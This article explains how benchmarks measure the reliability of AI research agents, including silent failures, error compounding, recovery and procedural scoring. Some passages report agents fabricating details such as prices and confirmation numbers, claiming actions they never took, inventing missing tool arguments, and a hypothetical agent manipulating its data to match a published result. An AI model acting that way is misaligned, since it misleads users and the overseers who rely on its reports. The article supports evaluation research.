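# Benchmarks for the reliability of AI research agents: measuring recovery from failure

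## What research agents do and how benchmarks score them

A research agent is a program built around a language model that plans a study, gathers data, runs code and reports a finding with little human supervision. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In most of these tasks, the tools respond and the files are complete. In actual research, servers often time out, tables have missing records, and plans turn out halfway through to be impossible. Several benchmarks from 2026 try to measure how an agent responds to such problems.

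Definitions of "agent" vary widely. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an agent if it, rather than a human, chooses what to do next within at least one stage of research. A program that only searches the literature can therefore qualify, but a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every step does not.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. It cannot open a file or query a database by itself, so it needs a surrounding program, called the scaffold (often also "harness"), to run tools for it. The scaffold lists the available tools in the model's input, such as a web search, a file reader and a Python interpreter, and describes the arguments each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that gives the tool's name and arguments.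 The scaffold runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the run exhausts its budget. Many agents also write out reasoning between calls, a pattern known as ReAct.

Runs can be long, averaging 92 steps when Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks drawn largely from published science in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. The full record of a run, including every call and result, is called its trajectory. What the agent writes in its trajectory can differ from the state of the world at the end. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the evaluation should check whether the database holds a reservation.

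The model can use only the text that the scaffold passes on, and scaffolds shorten that text. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured the loss in an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems. The scaffold cut long tool results at 6,000 characters, regardless of content. In one real listing of 33,370 characters, all 128 records of the kind that held the evidence came after the cut. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, so *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 16 pairs of the two.

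### A study with half its data

Papers divide a research project into different numbers of stages. Fei and colleagues use six, from forming an idea to reviewing the finished report. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents re-test published claims from the social sciences, uses three. Most schemes roughly fit a sequence of question, plan, data, analysis, check and report. These stages depend on one another, as an invented case shows.

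Suppose an economics paper reports that a job-training scheme raised participants' earnings by 8 per cent, and someone asks an agent to re-estimate the effect from records in an online archive. The agent reads the paper and plans to download every record for participants and the comparison group, drop the incomplete entries, fit the paper's regression and compare the result with the reported 8 per cent. A careful plan also states in advance what will count as agreement. Nguyen and colleagues require this of their agents, and usually count a result as agreeing if the effect is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and has the same pattern as the original.

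The agent then downloads the data. The archive holds 40,000 matching records, but its server returns at most 20,000 per request, in order of enrolment year, with no message about the rest. The file opens normally and has all the right columns.

Suppose the job training scheme had an effect of about 2 per cent for early participants and about 14 per cent for later ones, so that the full archive would give roughly 8 per cent. Because of the server's default setting, the agent has only the early half. Its regression gives 2 per cent, and the code runs without an error. At the check stage, the agent reruns the script and gets the same result because the script reads the same file. With no sign of a failure at any step, the agent concludes in its report that the archive does not support the published effect.

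Most of the error comes from the order of the rows. If they had been in random order, the estimate would probably have stayed near 8. Its standard error would have grown by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two, because precision depends on the square root of the sample size. The agent could notice the truncation from the paper's own sample size, a separate query that counts the matching records, or the last enrolment year in the file, but only if it checks.

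Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, define this kind of event by three conditions: the tool call appears to succeed, the returned information falls short of what the task needs, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the shortfall. In their example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". They call the growth of such an error on its way to the conclusion "silent amplification". A fault that meets the three conditions is silent, whereas a time-out that reaches the agent as an error message is visible.

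Row limits of this kind are common. GAVO's *Doing Large-Scale ADQL Queries*, a post from a German astronomy data centre, says that its service returns at most 20,000 rows by default. The post then plots stars from the Gaia satellite's catalogue that are about 300 parsecs away. With a limit of 3,000 rows, the plot shows little besides the main sequence, the band where most ordinary stars lie. With 30,000 rows, a branch of giant stars appears, and with all 330,545, another branch does too. Someone who saw only the first plot could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the giants.

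Some services signal more clearly than others that a row limit has cut off a result. In the documentation of Astroquery, a Python library for querying astronomical archives, a query limited to 8 rows ends with the notice "Query finished". The cross-matching service of CDS, the Strasbourg astronomical data centre, does mark a truncated result in one output format, but only with a single line of metadata outside the table. An agent whose code reads only the table therefore gets no warning, as in the invented archive.

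### What a benchmark can score

A benchmark could score the job-training run on a single step, its procedure, its final result or the agent's behaviour after the failure, and the verdicts would differ.

To score a single step, the tester supplies a correct version of everything that comes before it and checks the agent's next answer or action. Some tests in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) includes in its synthesis of agent failures, score tool calls this way. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a call into smaller decisions: whether to use a tool, which one to use, and what arguments to give it. The agent's download request would pass on every count, and its regression code would also pass if the tester supplied the file.

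Procedure means whether the steps as a whole are the right ones in a workable order. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with everyday instructions from the website wikiHow in which a step is missing, wrong or out of place, and nobody carries the instructions out. Download, clean, estimate, compare is a sound procedure. If the reference procedure also included a count of the rows, an agent would lose marks for leaving it out. An agent that listed the count would get full marks, but the score wouldn't show what it does when the count is 20,000 and the paper has 40,000.

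In this example, the fault shows up in the final result, since 2 is not 8. GAIA, a set of questions that need web browsing and several tools, also scores the final result. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for it, each question has one verifiable answer, which the agent must match. But a wrong answer has many possible causes, and Fei and colleagues object that scoring only the endpoint records that an agent failed, not where or why. A right answer can also hide a fault. If the archive's rows had come in random order, the agent would have passed with half the data, unaware that the rest existed.

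To test how an agent behaves after a failure, the tester has to cause one. *UndoBench* (2026) does so in 36 scenarios built on business workflows, and pairs each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task under the same random seed. In the job-training case, the tester would deliberately truncate the download. The agent might request the remaining rows or find the same records in another archive. It might also stop and state that it could obtain only half of them. This is an honest failure, and it is the best possible outcome if the rest cannot be obtained. Noticing the gap and repairing it are separate abilities, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) studies both fault detection and recovery.

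ReplicatorBench comes close to the invented case. Its agents must search the web for suitable data and are scored on the addresses they find. For the later stages, they receive a data package that the benchmark's makers prepared, "to avoid error propagation". This design is reasonable because it keeps a bad search from spoiling the test of the analysis. But it also prevents the event in question, since no agent can base its conclusions on its own incomplete download.

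### How the grading works

Anthropic uses "grader" to mean whatever turns a run into a score. The simplest grader checks whether the agent's answer matches a stored one, exactly or within a tolerance. It is cheap to run and always gives the same answer the same score, but it only works for questions with one right answer, and many research questions don't have one.

A state check inspects what the agent left behind. For the flight, it would query the reservations table; for the job-training study, it could count the rows in the saved data file, and a file with 20,000 rows would fail. Wang and colleagues score their research tasks pass or fail, using test scripts of this general type. They prefer this to giving partial credit for steps, which can penalise a valid route that the test's author did not foresee. End-state tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Anthropic describes a test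 that failed a model for finding a loophole in an airline's policy, even though the model got the customer a better solution than expected.

To score several aspects of quality, graders use a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *ARE-bench* (2026), which sets research requests in real workspaces, sorts its checklist items into completeness, correctness and compliance with constraints. The job-training report would probably score well on completeness, since every file and table the user wanted is there. ReplicatorBench divides 39 studies into 3,128 gradable items, so an agent that extracts the claim correctly but gets the regression wrong still gets credit for the extraction.

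At that scale, another language model, called the model judge, usually applies the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues have their judge rate most items from 0 to 3 against what human researchers wrote about the same study. A model judge can handle free text, but its verdicts vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human experts. What the judge can read matters at least as much. A judge given only the job-training report would find a clear account of a competent regression. Fei and colleagues also give their judge the code, logs and data files, and let it run code, because an agent may claim a result that its own code never produced. Even then, a judge that opened the truncated file would need the archive's row count to detect that rows were missing.

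The scoring rule can also hide differences in how agents behaved. In ReplicatorBench, the agent decides whether each study's criteria were met, and its verdict should match the human team's. If it reaches no verdict, for instance because its code would not run, the benchmark marks it incorrect. This is a defensible way to measure how often agents reach the right conclusion. It is less suitable for measuring reliability, because an agent that stopped and disclosed that rows were missing would score no better on that item than one that confidently reported a false finding.

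### The claim to test

All this suggests that high scores on single steps and on procedure don't show how an agent behaves after a failure. Tests of single steps give the agent a correct history, and tests of procedure often execute nothing, so neither has to present the agent with a result it should distrust. *UndoBench* finds that agent benchmarks in general run almost exclusively in undisturbed conditions, and *When Tools Fail* (2026) finds that they rarely isolate recovery. Wang and colleagues add that research benchmarks mostly measure completion and final outcomes, and neglect careful verification and awareness of uncertainty. All three papers introduce their own benchmarks, which gives them some reason to find fault with older ones. Mohammadi and colleagues' 2025 survey already included the idea of making tools fail on purpose.

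An agent's ability to recover from failure may be unknown without being bad, and scores on steps and procedures could still predict it in practice. An agent that knows what a sound analysis looks like may therefore be quicker to notice that a file ends in the wrong year. One StepBench task, finding the wrong step in a plausible list, resembles that kind of noticing. If the agents that score best on steps and procedures were also, fairly consistently, the ones that recover, these cheaper tests could stand in for the expensive test of recovery. Finding out requires measuring the same agents on both, with deliberately placed faults and clean runs for comparison.

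## Accuracy on a single step

The simplest test that might substitute for a more expensive test of recovery measures single-step accuracy, which is how often a model's next answer or action is right. A simple calculation turns that accuracy into a forecast for a long run, but the forecast depends heavily on what the agent does after an error.

### Grading one call or one answer

In the basic cases of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025), a model receives a user's request and a description of one or more functions and their arguments, and must write the correct call. The grader parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a breakdown of the code into its parts, and compares the function's name and arguments with those of an accepted answer. The grader doesn't have to run the functions, so the method scales easily to thousands of them. Some cases need several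 calls at once. In others, no function fits and the model should make no call.

The agent in the job-training example would get full marks here for requesting all the matching records. The server's row limit would not affect the score, because these cases end before the server returns any results.

The leaderboard's multi-turn part has 1,000 cases in settings such as travel booking, trading and file management, according to LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3*. The model makes a series of calls over several exchanges, the benchmark executes them, and the grader checks the state of the system afterwards. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, also lists variants in which a function or an argument is missing, so the model has to notice the gap. In NoisyToolBench, a benchmark that *Beyond the Leaderboard* covers, models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing argument instead of asking for it.

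Version 4, from July 2025, adds memory tasks and web searches. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, lists error recovery among the things the searches test. The overall score is no longer a measure of single-step accuracy, because these additions make up 40 per cent of it and multi-turn tasks another 30. The remaining 30 per cent covers single calls and avoiding calls that shouldn't be made.

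A model's scores can differ a lot between parts of the benchmark. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page copies its figures from the official leaderboard, which was last updated in April 2026 and so lacks the strongest current models. The 56 model variants listed range from 7.2 to 77.5 per cent overall. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scores about 88 per cent on single calls from the expert-written set, 81 on user-contributed ones, 68 on multi-turn tasks and 56 on memory.

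*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests one-step reasoning in newer models. It gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people can solve in a minute or so, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The models had one turn and no tools. The top five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8 per cent. Their accuracy on everyday questions of this kind is presumably higher, since the test includes only prompts that at least one earlier model got wrong.

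### From one step to fifty

If an agent gets each of a run's n steps right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the run, then the run succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98 and n = 50, that is 36 per cent. Raising p to 0.99 gives 61 per cent.

Now let the agent recover. It notices an error with probability d and, having noticed it, repairs it with probability r. A step can then end well in two ways: the agent gets it right at once, with probability p, or gets it wrong, notices and repairs it, with probability (1 − p)dr. The effective step accuracy is the sum:

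p + (1 − p)dr

With p still at 0.98 and dr = 0.8, the effective accuracy is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.996, and all fifty steps succeed 82 per cent of the time. The share of steps that stay wrong is (1 − p)(1 − dr), so repairing four errors in five has the same effect as cutting the agent's own error rate from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

| Step accuracy p | Recovery dr | Effective accuracy | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
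|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.980 | 36% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.990 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.994 | 74% | 115 |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.996 | 82% | 173 |

An agent with a step accuracy of 0.97 that recovers well from errors outperforms one with a step accuracy of 0.99 that never recovers, so ranking them by single-step accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

The same formula applies to faults from outside the agent. If an agent never makes a mistake but its tools fail on 2 per cent of its steps, and it cannot recover from those failures, its chance of getting through fifty steps is again 36 per cent. Improving the agent's own accuracy cannot raise that figure, because it already makes no errors.

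### Errors that cluster

Errors tend to cluster in certain runs, so pⁿ, which assumes they are independent, underestimates how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 1.00 in half its runs and 0.96 in the other half. Its average step accuracy is 0.98, which would give a 36 per cent success rate over fifty steps if errors were independent. The agent actually succeeds in 56 per cent of runs, because the errors are concentrated in runs that were likely to fail anyway.

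*Humanity's First Exam* shows how strong this effect can be. Its prompts come in families of four, with the same logic but different details. Kelly and colleagues run each prompt four times and estimate how often a model gets all 16 runs of a family right. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 97.8 per cent on single runs. If each run independently had that chance of success, the model would get all 16 right 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶), but the measured figure is 92.4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averages 91.2 per cent on single runs, which would give 23 per cent under the same assumption, but the measured figure is 63.0 per cent. Errors still compound, since the gap between the two models grows from 6.6 points on one run to 29.4 points on sixteen.

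A model that fails a prompt tends to fail it again, and about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Failures on different prompts in the same family are much less closely related. For the top 12 models, the chance of getting all four prompts in a family right was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than it would be if failures on those prompts were independent.

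This also affects recovery. The formula uses one value of r for all errors, but retrying doesn't help when a model always gets a question wrong. A second model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt in one family of spatial puzzles.

In a long run, one error can also lead to others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple addition task. The model sees a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it tests only execution.

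The models in the main experiment had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without an error fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 0.99, that share would have stayed above half until about turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To separate the effect of the growing input from the effect of the errors in it, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With an error-free history, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a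 language model to continue a text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. They also report the effect in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

A single-step test gives the model a correct history. If a model's own earlier errors make it less accurate, the test overstates its accuracy later in a run that has already gone wrong.

Reasoning models, however, write out their thinking before each answer. When reasoning was switched on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed these models towards solving the task instead of continuing the text, and that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may let each turn start afresh. Removing the earlier history also helped models without reasoning,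 but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly. Since most agents now use reasoning models, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was.

However, a model can be unaffected by an earlier error without repairing it. The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. After one mistake, a model can therefore get every later turn right and still finish with the wrong sum. The agent in the job-training example similarly ran a correct regression on half the data.

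### Harmless errors and harmful repairs

Some errors are harmless. A misspelt column name usually produces an error message and adds one step, and a fruitless search adds little more. If half of an agent's errors are harmless, a step accuracy of 0.98 is in effect 0.99. Noticing an error only counts if the agent does so before reporting its conclusion.

An agent that checks its work will also sometimes "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils a share m of its right steps, its effective accuracy becomes p(1 − m) + (1 − p)dr. With p = 0.98, dr = 0.8 and m = 0.01, that comes to 0.986, and the success rate over fifty steps falls from 82 per cent to 50 per cent. Even a small m does this much harm because right steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. When m is about 1.6 per cent, the damage cancels the whole benefit of recovery. Measuring this damage requires test runs in which nothing is wrong,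 as well as runs with real faults.

A model can fail to report a correct result even when nobody tries to repair it. The failures in *Humanity's First Exam* included 132 slips in simple text procedures, most of them by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer.

### How far small gains reach

The formula also supports an argument for single-step accuracy. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that an agent can complete at that rate:

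n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 0.5, this is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues argue from this relation that benchmarks of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. To go from 32 steps to 64, an agent must raise its accuracy from 0.979 to 0.989, and each further doubling takes a smaller gain than the last. If accuracy keeps rising, agents might complete long projects with few errors of their own to recover from.

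A second experiment with the dictionary task supports them. This time, the model received many words in a single turn, and the experiment measured how many it could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940. This small difference in p let GPT-5 handle tasks five times as long, but an ordinary single-step test with a few hundred questions could not detect it.

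The length of real tasks that models can complete has also grown fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this length as a time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the time people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 per cent, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

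Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough.

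METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its task set. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It puts the earlier pace at a doubling every four months.

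The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear that single-step accuracy explains the trend. In its 2025 post about the original study, METR observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. But METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that completes such a task has probably noticed and repaired several of its own mistakes. A longer horizon can therefore come from a higher p, d or r, and the measurement does not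 separate them.

### What a 50 per cent threshold leaves out

A user who needs an agent to succeed more than half the time has to give it much shorter tasks. GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent success was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. With a constant error rate, the formula would predict 44 minutes at 80 per cent and about two minutes at 99 per cent. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

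The 80 per cent figure is so low partly because the tasks differ from one another. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore not change the outcome for many tasks of that length. The user may not know beforehand which kind of task they have.

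The horizon also counts all failures alike, so an honest failure scores no better than a confident wrong answer, as in ReplicatorBench.

METR's standard tasks are well specified, self-contained and automatically scored. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR often restarts runs when its own testing infrastructure breaks. This is fair to the model, but the score then omits some of the failures an agent would meet in actual use.

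The gain that a given multiple of task length represents also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some task lengths also have little data. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025.

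How well the horizons apply to everyday work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizons Naam derives from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolates the METR horizons from a general index of model capability, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, a gap of that size is hard to attribute to noise, and METR's own results on messier tasks point in the same direction.

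The November update found a similar weakness in tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritise the wrong information in an open-ended research task. Mistakes like these produce no error message, and an agent that picks the wrong measure can still carry out every later step correctly.

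## Correct procedure and sound plans

A badly chosen measure of success is a flaw in the plan, not in any single step. Benchmarks measure procedural correctness, or how well an agent's steps match a valid or prescribed procedure, in three ways. Some test whether a model knows which steps a task needs and in what order. Others compare the agent's plan or actions with a reference trajectory, a worked solution to the same task. A third group checks whether the agent obeyed certain rules, regardless of its approach.

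An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the agent in the job-training example gets an estimate of 2 per cent, then drops different groups of people until the estimate reaches 8. It can put the steps in the right order and its result matches the paper, but it has abandoned the analysis it committed to in advance.

### Knowing the order of steps

Rahmani and colleagues built StepBench from 6,885 wikiHow procedures, each with a goal and an ordered list of steps. They turned each procedure into five tasks. The model chooses the last step from four options, chooses the step that belongs in a gap, finds a step that comes from a different procedure, puts shuffled steps back in order, or writes the next step. Separately, each model writes a whole plan from the goal alone, and a small model checks the plan for errors that would prevent it from working. One plan for turning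 all-purpose flour into cake flour included sifting the flour several times but left out the cornstarch needed to make cake flour.

Ordering was the hardest task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but restored the exact order of only 63.0 per cent of procedures. It got the order right for 86.8 per cent of those with two steps and 33.1 per cent of those with nine or more. These figures probably understate the model's ability, since some steps can be swapped without harm, and the judge found 92.1 per cent of its whole plans valid. The reference lists are also imperfect. Three people checked each of 200 procedures, and 81.5 per cent were judged correct by at least two of them.

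Across 14 configurations of 12 models, the ordering score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of valid plans, so it is an easy way to rank models by the quality of their plans. But nobody carried out the plans, so the correlation only links one measure of procedure to another. Finding the wrong step, the task that most resembles noticing a fault, is partly a separate skill from planning. Two versions of Qwen3 4B found the wrong step about equally often (49.7 and 49.9 per cent), but one wrote valid plans 11.2 per cent of the time and the other 57.3 per cent.

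### Plans that assume working tools

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models plan with software tools, without executing the plans or actions they write. In 1,109 whole-plan cases, a model is given a request and a list of tools, and writes the entire plan at once, including every tool call in order. In 900 step-wise cases, it is given part of a run, with the results so far, and writes the next one to three actions.

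A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each answer with a reference solution but is instructed to pass other valid solutions too. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 92 per cent of the time with the reference and 81 per cent without it. For valid answers, the match was 98 per cent when the answer followed the reference and 93 per cent when it departed from it.

The whole-plan prompt tells the model to assume that "All Tools Work Perfectly" and that the request is solvable. For 639 of the 1,109 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the underlying reference run by expanding an older task, under instructions that every tool call must succeed. This is a sensible way to isolate planning from problems in execution, but it means these plans never have to allow for a failure.

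In another 300 cases, Sun and colleagues take a partial run, replace the output of an important tool with an error, and add an alternative tool to the list. In one case, the agent is planning a rooftop dinner and its air-quality tool breaks. A tool with a different name but the same function is available, and the model must write the next action. Choosing the designated replacement counts as the best response, while retrying the broken tool or giving up counts as wrong.

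The judge is also instructed to accept any other tool that could reasonably do the job, which changes the results considerably. The last column of the table adds these cases.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Chose the designated replacement | Chose any suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 76.3% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 78.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
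| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 44.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 42.3% | 88.6% |

GPT-4o trails GPT-5 by 34 points if only the designated replacement counts as correct, but by 5 if any suitable tool does. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date, but the pattern across models is still informative. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote a correct whole plan less than a third as often as Gemini 3 Pro, yet responded to the broken tool almost as well. Across all 12 models, whole-plan scores only partly predict whether a model chooses the replacement, with a rank correlation of about 0.68.

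The benchmark also tests only the first step of a recovery. It never runs the chosen tool, so it cannot test whether the new call works, whether the agent uses the result properly or whether the dinner plan gets finished. A model that picks the right substitute but would misread its output still gets full marks. The fault is also easy to handle because, unlike the agent with the truncated download, the model gets an error message and already has a substitute on its list.

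Sun and colleagues separately tested whether models admit failure, using 400 cases with no solution. In some of these, they removed the tools the task required, so the model should have declined. GPT-5 declined in 75 per cent of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16 per cent, although the two chose the replacement for a broken tool about equally often. A model can therefore be good at replacing broken tools and still carry on when no replacement exists.

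### Valid calls and broken rules

A benchmark can use rules to judge a run without prescribing the steps the agent must take. The most basic rules are those of the tools, and *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these to score runs. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any values the call refers to are available, and the current state permits the action. A program replays the agent's calls in order and records the first one that is not executable. Any sequence of executable calls gets full credit, whether or not it matches a reference.

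Three numbers then account for an agent's overall success. If a share q of runs contains only valid calls, a share s of those runs succeeds, and a share r of the other runs succeeds despite an invalid call, the success rate is:

qs + (1 − q)r

In one condition, Llama 4 Maverick attempted 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard while following a plan written in advance. Only 10 runs were free of invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. Of the 190 runs with invalid calls, 138 also succeeded. The agent therefore completed 74 per cent of its tasks, even though only 5 per cent of its runs were valid throughout. Recovering from an invalid call can be simple. For example, an agent that fails to delete a contact because it lacks the identifier can look it up and try again.

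The full experiment covered 6,768 runs, with three models, four agent designs and 564 tasks from three benchmarks. In one case, two agents ranked in opposite orders on a procedure score and on recovery. With GPT-5.4 on the Berkeley tasks, a plain ReAct agent made only valid calls in 69 per cent of runs, while an agent that followed an unchecked plan did so in 47 per cent. But the ReAct agent recovered in none of its 61 runs with an invalid call, while the plan-following agent recovered in 88 per cent of its 106. The plan-following agent also completed more tasks overall, at 94 per cent compared with 61 per cent for the ReAct agent.

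This does not prove that the plan-following agent is better at recovery. Each agent made its own mistakes, and the plan-following agent's may have been easier to repair. A fair comparison needs the same fault at the same point in both agents' runs, which is the purpose of fault injection.

When Rezaeian and colleagues had a model check the plan before the agent began, 94 per cent of the GPT-5.4 runs on the Berkeley tasks were valid throughout, with no loss of overall success. This benefit did not appear on τ³-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated customer. In one paired comparison, checking changed the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0) and used about 40,000 more tokens per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies and changes in the system may make plans outdated, though they did not test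 this.

A valid call can still be the wrong one, or return incomplete data, as in the truncated download.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied stricter rules. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same family. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent in each transcript had followed company policy, described it accurately, reported data faithfully, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Cao and colleagues call a success corrupt if it violates any of these six conditions.

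Depending on the model and the domain, 27 to 78 per cent of successes were corrupt, meaning that they involved a violation. In retail, Mistral completed 68 per cent of its runs and Kimi 61 per cent, but when only successes without a violation are counted, Kimi's rate was 27 per cent and Mistral's 16. GPT-5 stayed ahead of both, though its rate fell from 79 to 58 per cent. The violations differed by model. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action but never made the call to carry it out, while Mistral often made up details such as prices and confirmation numbers.

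GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as other models', but the researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95 per cent of them. That check could not reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed. The scoring is also severe, because an inaccurate remark about policy disqualifies a run just as a forbidden transaction does.

The study is a good argument for checking procedure, since the final state of a database doesn't show whether an agent gave a customer false information. A research benchmark could use the same approach to catch fabricated results. But the approach requires written rules, and many research norms are unwritten, including how to revise a hypothesis when the evidence changes.

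### Why a high score can miss resilience

The argument that procedure scores can miss resilience has three premises. One is that the reference path assumes working tools. *Agent Planning Benchmark* makes this assumption explicit for most of its whole-plan cases. In other benchmarks, the premise holds whenever the reference path comes from a run in which nothing failed.

Another premise is that a valid detour can look like an error. The Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of tools that two runs share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the reference for the job-training study uses four tools: one each to download, clean, estimate and compare. An agent that uses those four on half the data scores 4/4, or 1. An agent that also counts the archive's records and fetches the missing ones from a second archive scores only 4/6, or 0.67, because the two extra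 tools it used to save the study count against it.

Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions omitted a legitimate alternative route, so one check accepted the agent's solution and another penalised it. Benchmarks can avoid this problem. Rezaeian and colleagues credit any valid sequence, Sun and colleagues tell their judge to accept alternatives, and some newer benchmarks build two solution paths into each task.

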